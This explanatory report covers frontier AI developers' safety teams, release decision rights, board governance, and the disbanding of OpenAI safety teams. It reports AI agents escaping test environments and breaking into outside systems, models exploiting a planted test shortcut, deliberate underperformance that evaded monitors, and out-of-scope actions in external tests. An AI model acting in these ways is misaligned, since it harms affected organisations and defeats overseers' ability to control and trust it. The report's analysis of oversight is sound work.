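# Safety teams, launch pressure and whistleblowing at frontier AI developers

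## How a frontier model reaches release and where safety staff come in

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Their safety staff test models for dangerous behaviour, build safeguards, or advise on whether a model is fit for release. Their findings can hold a model back. Launch pressure is any commercial or competitive reason to release a model sooner than the safety work would otherwise allow.

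"Safety team" is a loose term for at least four kinds of job. Dangerous-capability testers measure whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a well-defended computer system. Alignment researchers try to make models behave as their developers intend. Product-safeguard staff build the filters, account rules and enforcement that apply once customers have the model. Policy staff write the rules on what a model may do and deal with lawmakers. In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI describes a similar division, with its risk work spread across pre-training, post-training, product development and policy. *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*, a news item on the company's first safety rules, also distinguishes the Preparedness team, which scores models for dangerous capabilities, from Safety Systems, which handles risks after deployment.

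The distinction matters whenever people argue over whether a company overruled "safety", because a developer can hire heavily for product safeguards and still give its capability testers almost no time.

### Training

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, is a useful example because the company published three dated posts about it in the four weeks before launch and a long technical report on the day. The launch came after an incident in July, when OpenAI agents taking a cyber test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The steps below are probably typical, though this release probably involved more stopping and starting than most.

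Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large dataset. The model then goes through reinforcement learning (RL), in which it attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. Engineers save successive versions, called checkpoints, and staff test some of these while training continues. A near-final version is a checkpoint that the company expects to ship with few further changes.

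Alignment researchers work on the rewards, so that a model does not learn to cheat or deceive. Other safety staff watch the runs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated monitors that page the safety, security and research teams when a model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary. If those teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are supposed to pause the work. OpenAI later replayed the July incident with the new monitors. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the alarm came about 30 minutes after the agents left their test environment and more than 30 hours before they reached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI was testing its own monitors on an incident it already knew about.

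By November, OpenAI also required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent, according to Raj (2026) in *Stopped in 35 secs*. A safety case is a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI called safety cases of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power an aspiration, and admitted that AI models make such rigour hard to reach.

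A delay at this stage leaves researchers and machines idle. After the July incident, OpenAI paused RL training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy, and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no sum. It estimated that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Amelia Glaese, the company's vice president of research and safety, said in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that people could not proceed with their work until it met the new requirements, "as long as it takes to get there".

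On 20 September, a model in training reached the internet through a network flaw, and OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. The company has since said that it lost ground to competitors by pausing and did not know at the time whether other laboratories held comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report.

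### Capability tests and the safety framework

A developer's published safety framework sets out which capabilities its testers look for and, if they find them, which safeguards the developer requires before going on. OpenAI issued its first in December 2023. When it tested Astra, the version in force was OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers capabilities that create new risks of severe harm. In May, OpenAI (2026) also published its Frontier Governance Framework, which applies parts of the Preparedness Framework to legal requirements in California and the European Union.

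The framework requires the developer to act on test results. A model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems and build working attacks on them. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a stated goal.

Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark of exploit writing. The testers suspected that the model might have seen the answers in training, so they built a new set from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did well on those too, and used two previously unknown flaws. Human experts then had it attack a hardened browser, and it built an attack that ran commands on the host machine. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it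 could not rule out the Critical level. By 1 September, it had decided that Astra was at the Critical level, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

Because of the finding, OpenAI paused all internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, well before any customer was waiting for the model. A significant number of jobs were still waiting on 18 August, and the company gave priority to those for safety and alignment.

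Safety frameworks also become outdated, and companies can revise them, so a threshold binds a company only until the company changes it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) noted that most of OpenAI's framework dates back to 2023 and that the company was rewriting it just as its models reached the thresholds it had envisioned.

### Safeguards and outside testing

Safeguard work on Astra addressed both misuse by people and unauthorised action by the model itself. To limit misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more firmly (it turned down 91.5% of disguised cyber requests in one test set, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol), added automated filters, and hired or assigned people to attack the protected model. The alignment staff also built traps to check for unauthorised action. In one test, they gave models nearly impossible hacking tasks and planted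 a shortcut in the surrounding test equipment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Sol tried to use the shortcut in 55.4% of runs at maximum reasoning effort, while Astra never did.

Some of these tests were "blocking", meaning that employees could not use Astra at all until it had passed them. A period of restricted internal use followed, then wider use by staff. Internal deployment is easy to overlook because no product launches, but a model used inside a company can reach the company's code and networks.

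This stage can delay a release and make the product worse. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, and it warned users that the finished safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work.

Outside groups also tested Astra. Gray Swan, a firm that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, hid malicious instructions in material that the model would read. It estimated that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in 8.5% of scenarios, compared with 27.0% for Sol. Results from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) were less reassuring. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that in a minority of AISI's cases, Astra still took actions outside its task, including simulated supply-chain attacks, even when the testers had spelled out the limits.

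Outside testing often falls short in the last stage before release. With GPT-5.5, an earlier model, AISI could not check the final configuration of the safeguards, so the public had only OpenAI's word that a known problem was fixed, a gap that Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) criticized. Outsiders need the version that will ship to do a proper check, but the company could be selling that version during the days they spend testing it.

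### The system card, the decision and the months after

On launch day the developer publishes a system card (some call it a model card), a report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Astra's covers topics including training data, jailbreaks, health advice and alignment. In it, OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's, and that under adversarial testing the model could deliberately underperform without the monitors detecting it.

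A system card is the company's own account, and OpenAI began to amend the GPT-6 Astra card within a week. On 9 September it expanded a caution that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings, and removed a comparison chart that it thought confusing. On 22 September it corrected health scores that a misconfigured test had produced. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes several of the card's conclusions, including some favourable ones, and argues that better behaviour in tests may be a warning sign. The card is still useful, but anyone who read only the 3 September version missed OpenAI's later changes.

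The release decision is whether to make a model available outside the company, with or without limits. OpenAI released Astra with limits, opening its most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers first. An internal advisory group may review the safety findings and a board committee oversees them, but safety staff mostly supply evidence for a decision that others make. Delay is most expensive at this stage, because the company has already paid for the training and tests, and a finished model earns nothing until it is released. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI named Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, as a model it had held back, and conceded that its new requirements slow releases.

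Safeguard staff continue to monitor a model after launch. OpenAI monitors all external use in which Astra operates tools, which it says takes significant computing power. If the monitor flags an action, ChatGPT users may have to approve it before the task continues, while API tasks stop. Difficult conversations from real use then become test material for later models.

### Safety culture

Two companies could follow all these steps and still treat an awkward test result quite differently. The difference is usually called safety culture, a term from nuclear power. An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced it in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident. The agency later admitted that the meaning was still open to interpretation, and the group defined the term in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), known in the field as INSAG-4. It is the set of characteristics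 and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which ensures that safety issues get, as an overriding priority, "the attention warranted by their significance". The 1991 definition covered only nuclear plants. The agency's 2016 wording, which ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019) reproduces, drops that restriction.

INSAG-4 goes beyond its definition to describe specific practices. Safety comes before production and project schedules when they conflict. Large organisations keep an independent unit that scrutinises safety and reports to senior management. Bonuses do not depend on output alone, and managers do not punish mistakes so harshly that people hide them. The group expected every organisation to reply that it already did all this, so it also offered signs an outsider could look for, such as whether staff follow procedures when a quicker way exists and what managers tell employees who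 worry that a safety problem is delaying a restart.

Those questions apply almost word for word to a model launch. The regulatory setting carries over less well, because INSAG-4 assumes that a regulator with adequate powers and funding backs the plant's own staff.

### Whistleblowing and its neighbours

When the ordinary process fails, staff may blow the whistle. *Organizational Dissidence* (Near and Miceli, 1985) gives the most widely used definition of whistleblowing: current or former members of an organisation disclose illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices under their employer's control to someone "able to effect action". Whistleblowers lack the authority to stop the practice, so they have to persuade someone who has it. They also judge for themselves what is "illegitimate", which is important for AI because a hasty launch may break no law.

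Scholars disagree on whether a complaint made inside the organisation counts as whistleblowing. Near and Miceli say it does, and they include people whose job obliges them to report wrongdoing, such as internal auditors. Some safety staff have a similar duty. A narrower definition, quoted in *Blowing Whistles on Transnational Social Media*, requires a moral protest outside the normal channels, and would probably exclude an engineer who used the company hotline.

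Three neighbouring acts need keeping apart from it:

- Leaking is the unauthorised release of confidential information for any motive. Someone who leaks a launch date exposes no wrongdoing; someone who leaks suppressed test results to a journalist is leaking and blowing the whistle at once.
- Internal dissent is disagreement with a decision that the company has every right to make. An engineer who argues for two more weeks of testing is dissenting, unless she believes the launch itself is wrongful and reports it as such.
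- Resignation is what Near and Miceli, borrowing from the economist Albert Hirschman, call exit, as opposed to voice. A researcher who leaves quietly has disclosed nothing. One who leaves and then publishes evidence has done both, since former members count.

### What the evidence consists of

Almost everything known about these matters comes from five kinds of source, and they are not equally good.

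Company documents are the best guide to what a developer tested, measured and promised. They are most believable when they disclose something embarrassing to the company, such as Astra's reduced monitorability. They reveal little about motives and rarely record who objected. For instance, Anthropic said it had delayed pretraining new models by six weeks for reasons unrelated to any security incident, as InfoCom reported, citing the American site TechCrunch. That statement doesn't establish why the company waited.

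Court records can be better evidence of motives, because litigation brings out testimony under oath, along with emails and contracts whose writers did not expect strangers to read them. These records can establish who knew what and when, though each side's lawyers pick the passages that help their client.

An allegation in the same court file deserves far less trust. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over an alleged culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", according to the attorney general's words quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The state has yet to prove that claim.

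When a source is named, readers can consider what that person knows and how they might be biased. Glaese knows how her company's pause worked but also has reason to present it well, while a departed critic may have the opposite bias. Both can vouch only for what they saw. Anonymous sources can reveal things nobody will say on the record, such as how many days testers really had, but readers can't assess these sources themselves and must trust the journalist's judgement of them. An anonymous account becomes more credible when a document or named witness later supports it.

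Reports by outside assessors should fill some of the gaps. But according to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research, one of four organisations that OpenAI admitted in November, can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential material, though not merely because a finding is unflattering.

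Most of the public record concerns OpenAI, because it had a high-profile incident and wrote about it at length, a state is suing it, and journalists follow it closely. The only record of Anthropic's six-week delay is a sentence or two in the press. A company may have a long record because it published more or was forced to disclose more, so the length of the record doesn't show that it is more careless than a rival with almost none.

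## Who has the formal power to stop a release

OpenAI's safety advisers can make a recommendation about a release but cannot stop it. The chief executive decides, and a committee of the board can reverse his decision. At Anthropic, the board and a body of outside trustees must approve certain decisions. At Google DeepMind, an internal forum approves launches. At Meta and xAI, each company is controlled by one person, so no committee could overrule him for long.

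Here, a veto means the authority to block a model's release even when the chief executive wants to ship it. Anything the chief executive can overrule counts as advice, however strongly worded.

### OpenAI

The rules are still those of the April 2025 Preparedness Framework, since OpenAI had apparently not published its planned rewrite by December 2026.

Under the 2025 text, staff run automated tests on each covered model and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across OpenAI, reviews the report and either decides whether the model has crossed a capability threshold or asks for deeper research. If the model has crossed one, the group also needs a Safeguards Report, which covers the ways severe harm could occur, the protection against each, and the remaining risk. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries,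 or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so many serious objections to a launch would never reach the group this way.

The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones. OpenAI expects it to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". The group can decide a few matters itself, such as whether the framework covers a doubtful case, but "OpenAI Leadership" makes the final decision on release, including whether to accept the remaining risk. The company defines Leadership as the chief executive or a person he designates. OpenAI says the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'", and Leadership can decide without it.

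Leadership also appoints the group's members and chair. Members serve one-year terms and leadership chooses whom to reappoint, so it could remove an inconvenient adviser by letting her term expire. OpenAI did not name the members when it published these rules, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

In its November 2026 account of how it manages risk, OpenAI requires a safety review before a model advances to each new stage, but says only that the resulting determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group. Under the 2025 text, the group reviews every covered deployment. The change could be a real loosening or just careless drafting.

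The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board has the closest thing to a veto. It can demand reports and review decisions, which the board may reverse where necessary. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair in September 2024, when Altman left the committee. Peters reported at the time, in *OpenAI is launching an 'independent' safety board*, that the committee could delay launches over safety concerns. In an October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, OpenAI accepted that the committee may halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.

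However, the framework doesn't require leadership to wait for the committee's consent. The committee has to notice a problem and step in. If it does so after launch, customers may already depend on the model.

OpenAI's release decisions are better documented inside the company than outside it. OpenAI undertakes to record the reports its advisory group receives and the group's decision and reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation. For major launches, OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for deploying but not the group's recommendation, so an outsider could read those reasons without learning that leadership had rejected the advice. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* adds a written explanation of why a model's risks are acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. The directors of OpenAI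 Ireland Limited also oversee these risks for the European Union.

In 2025 OpenAI committed to halting development of any model that reached the Critical cyber level until it had specified adequate safeguards. It expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but Astra reached it first. OpenAI described the stronger safeguards in the same post that designated Astra Critical, so it was working out the conditions for continuing development at about the time it needed them.

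OpenAI slowed the model down in August, which is probably the most consequential use of stopping power on its public record. But The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* noted that the company had not said who made the decision. The article also reported that biological and cyber risk now had separate owners instead of one team that saw all the risks together. OpenAI disputes this. If the article is right, the advisory group now has to combine the separate assessments itself.

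### Anthropic

Anthropic (2026) listed four versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between February and May, ending with version 3.3. The policy has long called for a Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive who oversees how the company carries it out. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, took the post in 2024.

Under version 2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, staff wrote a report on a model's capabilities, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer together made the final determination and decided any deployment questions. If both had to agree, the officer held something closer to a veto than anyone on OpenAI's advisory group does, although he was still the chief executive's subordinate. Anthropic's notes on later versions list no change of decision-maker, but version 3.0 was a comprehensive rewrite, so this arrangement may have changed.

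That rewrite brought in Risk Reports, in which Anthropic must give its reasons for continuing to develop and deploy its models. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that these cover both overall risk and marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what other companies' models already pose. If a decision to go ahead rests partly on marginal risk, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve. (How rivals' conduct can loosen a developer's rules is a subject for a later section.)

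The Trust is a body of outside trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, and its founders designed it to elect a majority of the company's directors. Since April 2026, the Trust has had the power to request an external review of a Risk Report and to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers, and the company has had to brief it regularly.

This is advance approval by people outside management, which OpenAI's framework lacks. But it covers only some decisions, and management writes the report that shows whether marginal risk played a part. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy also made explicit that the company may pause development whenever it thinks fit, even if the policy does not require it. Executives therefore remain free to stop, but anyone who disagrees with them gains no new power.

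People have doubted the Trust from the start. In a LessWrong discussion of *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* and the Trust, a commenter argued that the directors of a public benefit corporation could fire its chief executive at enormous cost to shareholders and still win in court, as long as they had used a reasonable process to weigh shareholders' interests. Anthropic's general counsel had apparently taken a narrower view of the directors' power, which the commenter saw as evidence that the Trust would not be a meaningful check. This is one reader's legal opinion, but the worry is reasonable because directors are unlikely to use a power that their own lawyer tells them they lack.

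As the tests become less conclusive, the outcome depends more on who has the authority to decide, because two careful people could read the same evidence and disagree. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but still published a report on the model's sabotage risk. It conceded that crossing the threshold was getting harder to rule out with confidence, and that doing so required more subjective judgements than it would like.

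### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google (2026) describes a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind that approves model releases, with separate reviews for the applications built on them. ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a third-party summary, adds that a designated governance body must approve a documented safety case before any broad deployment. On paper, that is a veto over the team that wants to launch, but the people who hold it work for the company that wants the product. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 text, called the new governance section "thin" and found that the framework still relied on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

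Meta replaced its rules in the same month with the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced the new framework and a Safety & Preparedness Report for the Muse Spark model. The older framework divided the work into three stages (planning, evaluating and mitigating, and deciding). Findings at any stage could go to a centralised review that involved senior decision-makers. Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive and controls a majority of the shareholder votes, so he can replace directors who overrule him.

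xAI (2026) has had a new framework in effect since 30 June. In an earlier version, from August 2025, the company said that it intended to designate "risk owners" who would be responsible for reducing particular risks. Such a person has a duty to fix a problem, which is some way from the authority to hold up a launch until someone has fixed it. Elon Musk controls the company.

The table sets advice apart from veto. "Inferred" marks an entry that rests on ownership or corporate structure rather than on a published procedure.

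| Developer | Gives advice | Decides on release | Can veto that decision | Written record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or designee | Board, through its Safety and Security Committee | Internal record of the group's reasoning; public reasons for major launches |
| Anthropic | Staff and external reviewers | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (version 2 rule) | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, where marginal risk is part of the case | Risk Reports with reasons for going ahead |
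| Google DeepMind | Staff who prepare the safety case | Launch Review forum | Google's senior management (inferred) | Documented safety case |
| Meta | Evaluation staff (inferred) | Senior decision-makers after central review (older framework) | Zuckerberg, as controlling shareholder (inferred) | Safety & Preparedness Report, as for Muse Spark |
| xAI | "Risk owners" (2025 framework) | Executives (inferred) | Musk, as controlling owner (inferred) | Published framework |

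### The OpenAI board in November 2023

A table like this cannot show whether a veto would hold if challenged. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors used their strongest power and removed the chief executive, but he was reinstated within days.

At that time a non-profit board controlled the company. Three of its six members worked there: Altman; Greg Brockman, the president and board chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, the head of Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. On 17 November Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman. They gave little explanation in their announcement beyond the charge that he was "not consistently candid in his communications" with them.

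Brockman resigned the same day. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had heard of the decision only minutes before the public, and soon offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Sutskever signed it too. OpenAI announced Altman's return within five days of the dismissal. Toner and McCauley left the board, and D'Angelo stayed on with two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers.

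The letter is good evidence of the staff's power, but it tells us little about whether the directors were right, because they had told employees almost nothing about their reasons. Many who signed were no doubt loyal to Altman or alarmed. They also had money at stake, since a planned sale of employee shares valued OpenAI at about $86 billion and would very likely have fallen through if the company had collapsed.

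Accounts differ on how much safety had to do with Altman's dismissal. Emmett Shear, whom the board brought in as interim chief executive, wrote during the crisis that the directors had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety. The law firm WilmerHale later interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents for the new board. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm concluded that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI released the summary on the day Altman rejoined the board and never published the full report.

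Toner and McCauley gave safety a larger part in their account. In *The Economist* in May 2024 they wrote that Altman's behaviour had undermined the board's oversight of key decisions and internal safety protocols. Toner said on the podcast *The TED AI Show* that Altman had given directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, and that they had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. She also accused him of lying to other directors to push her off the board after she co-wrote a paper he disliked. Taylor and Summers rejected Toner and McCauley's account and pointed to WilmerHale's findings. Altman conceded that he should have handled the dispute over the paper with more grace. In January 2025 he called the affair a failure of governance by well-meaning people, including himself.

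In October 2025, lawyers questioned Sutskever under oath for *Musk v. OpenAI*, the lawsuit in which Musk accuses OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose. Sutskever had written a 52-page memo to the three outside directors, accusing Altman at the start of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting his executives against one another. He testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, and had waited until a majority of the board was not obviously friendly to Altman. Much of the memo's evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and Sutskever had not checked some of it with the people concerned.

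These accounts can be reconciled. The directors removed Altman because they had come to believe that they could not trust what he told them, including what he told them about safety procedures. They were not trying to block a dangerous model, and in no account did they dismiss him to stop a particular launch.

### What makes a veto usable

OpenAI's 2023 board used its legal authority and still failed, first of all because it lacked information. Directors learned of a product launch from social media, too late to veto it. When they did act, they relied heavily on material from one executive, much of it second-hand, and could not defend the decision in detail.

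OpenAI's present committee can demand reports, but it has to know what to ask for, and leadership controls most of the available information. Employees have the right to request a summary of the advisory group's findings, which helps a little because a worried employee can at least learn that a recommendation exists. Anthropic's Trust is better placed to verify what it is told, because reviewers it has approved can check management's account. OpenAI has begun to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work within the company and have access to its staff and systems but no vote on a launch.

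The three outside directors in 2023 held no OpenAI shares and did not work there, so a lack of independence was not the main problem. The Safety Advisory Group is much less independent, because its members work for the person they advise and he can remove them at will. Kolter is more independent, because under the 2025 arrangement he sits on the board of the non-profit foundation but not on the board of the company it controls.

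But people with no stake in a company may also have few friends in it, a drawback that designers of such bodies tend to overlook. The outside directors had nobody to explain their case to the staff, and WilmerHale noted that they had acted in haste, without warning key stakeholders or giving Altman a chance to respond. Sutskever attributed the rushed process to the board's inexperience. He also testified that Toner had said, in effect, that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. That may have been right under OpenAI's charter, but a veto-holder who takes this position needs colleagues who will still support it after most of the staff threaten to resign, and the board had too few of them.

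Holding back one model for a month is a much smaller step than firing a popular chief executive. Staff and investors would complain, but few would walk out, especially if the committee could point to a failed test. The power to delay a release is therefore probably easier to use than the power to remove the person who ordered it. But if a chief executive resists the delay or keeps the committee poorly informed, the directors' last resort is still dismissal, which everyone involved knows failed in 2023.

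OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra does not show that Kolter's committee can block a release, because leadership can always stop a launch it no longer wants. The committee's power would be tested only if it rejected a release that the chief executive supported. When the Associated Press asked Kolter in November 2025 whether the committee had ever halted a release or demanded changes to one, he declined to answer, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings.

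## Staff, computing power and reporting lines

The people who can stop a release depend on safety staff for evidence, which takes a lot of resources to produce. Capability testers need graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which AI models train and run. They may have to repeat a test many times, because a model that fails nine attempts can succeed on the tenth. They also need to see how the company built the model and how it has behaved. ITPro reported that when OpenAI agreed to admit outside assessors in November 2026, it offered them model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and talks with the engineers responsible, depending on the evaluation. An in-house team would find it hard to work with less access.

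Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives an example of what a company can miss when it doesn't review all its logs. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts after the tests had ended. In July it disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during outside tests.

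Safety staff also need a manager whose success doesn't depend on the launch. A manager who has promised a date has a reason to cut a test short or soften its result, even if nobody tells her to. One solution is an independent unit that reports to senior management, as INSAG-4 recommends for nuclear operators.

### The Superalignment team

OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted less than a year, despite a famous leader and a public promise of computing power. The company announced the team on 5 July 2023, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, the head of alignment. Their goal was to work out within four years how to control superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

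Their plan depended on computing power from the start. They wanted to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one and run it at enormous scale. Before they could trust it, they would have to train it with other AI systems as judges, search its behaviour and internal workings for problems, and train misaligned models to check that their methods detected the misalignment.

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI dedicated "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligent AI. It called the new Superalignment team its main research bet but expected many other teams to contribute, so it did not promise the 20% to that team alone.

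The schedule was vague too. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023, the promise could have meant 20 units in each of the four years or 20 units in total. That total could have been spread evenly, at 5 units a year, or provided mostly in the last year, with 1 or 2 units in each of the first three years and 14 to 17 in the fourth. According to a source in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), nobody ever told the team which reading was right. Because the promise covered only computing power secured by July 2023, the promised amount would also shrink as a share of OpenAI's total whenever the company bought more chips.

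Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received close to 20%. The team got its computing power through the company's ordinary budget, which executives reassessed every quarter. Researchers with a new idea between budget meetings could ask for extra capacity, known as "flex" compute, but executives routinely refused Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Murati took part in the decisions. The team published experiments in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held up its more ambitious work.

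Tech Brew, citing an April 2026 *New Yorker* article, later put the team's share of computing power at about 1–2%, on the oldest hardware. That would be compatible with the slowest of the possible schedules. But OpenAI closed the team before the larger allocations would have begun, so a slow schedule is a defence only if other teams were receiving the rest. OpenAI did not respond when Kahn asked for comment.

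Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared for their jobs or their shares in the company. They may well have been bitter, but the shortage of computing power seems well established, because six people agreed on it and Leike complained about it publicly when he resigned.

The cause of the shortage is less certain. Five sources said that it worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and then stopped coming to work. He had been the only member of the team with enough influence to win arguments over computing power, and he lost his standing with colleagues in a week. Another source said that the team had been short from the beginning. Both accounts could be true. In either case, the team had no guaranteed budget, and its supply depended heavily on Sutskever's standing.

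Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. OpenAI then told the remaining staff, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them elsewhere in the company. Goldman (2024) cited a Bloomberg report that the work would go into OpenAI's broader research efforts. Altman and Greg Brockman replied to Leike that they wanted "a very tight feedback loop" between safety and capabilities, with more testing of models under development and less theory about future ones. By late August, Fortune (2024) had named eight more safety researchers who had left, including co-founder John Schulman.

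### Later closures and reorganisations

In October 2024 OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system as capable as a person. Its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned, and the company moved the other members to different teams. A colleague who had worked with him on policy for dangerous-capability tests left soon after, citing the team's closure as one reason.

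OpenAI closed its Mission Alignment team in early 2026. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had transferred the team's seven employees and made their leader, Joshua Achiam, its "chief futurist". According to Data Phoenix, OpenAI called the team a support function that helped staff and the public understand the company's mission, and attributed the change to routine reorganisation. If that description is fair, the team did not test models or build safeguards, and closing it probably had little effect on release decisions. Critics who count it among the lost safety teams slightly overstate the pattern.

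Changes at the top of the Preparedness team, which tested for catastrophic risks, matter more. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over in July 2024 and stepped down the following spring to become an intern on a healthcare team. Fortune's *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’* (2025) reported that OpenAI was advertising for a new head in December 2025 at about $550,000 a year. The salary shows that OpenAI wanted a senior person, but not how many staff or chips that person would control. The following February, Altman announced that he had hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic and called him "by far the best candidate", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*.

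Scandinaro held the job for about five months, which is little time for a head to build authority with the people who run launches. He now works on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems.

In July 2026 OpenAI also put its safety teams under Glaese, the head of alignment, whose job grew to cover both research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left, and Saachi Jain became interim head, reporting to Glaese. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, described the change as part of a long series of departures and closures.

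The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of that month. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, relayed the company's explanation that it was simplifying itself before going public. OpenAI denied the closure. In ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), a spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The Next Web noted that OpenAI had not disputed that the work was divided among senior staff in existing teams, and that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its story. The two sides therefore disagree mostly over whether this arrangement still counts as a team.

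Commercial managers were also leaving OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) listed the chief revenue officer's exit alongside the safety and ethics departures, and The Next Web cited a count of twelve executive departures that year. With so much turnover, a safety leader's exit is weak evidence of a dispute over safety unless that person says there was one.

### Does spreading safety staff strengthen their work?

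Since 2024, OpenAI's managers have defended these changes on much the same grounds, arguing that safety staff do better work when they are close to the people who build the models. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, made the case most fully in July 2026. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), citing Wired, reports that he said integration would give safety "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

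This arrangement has considerable advantages. A tester who joins a project early can ask for a change while it is still easy to make, and engineers can easily ignore a central team that sends them reports about systems it barely knows. Superalignment was a separate team, and being separate did not help it get chips. Other developers also see the appeal. In a recruitment notice for one of its safety research groups, Anthropic said that working closely with the staff who run its safeguards would bring rapid feedback on whether the group's methods worked. This was a hope about a new group, and Anthropic had no results to report yet.

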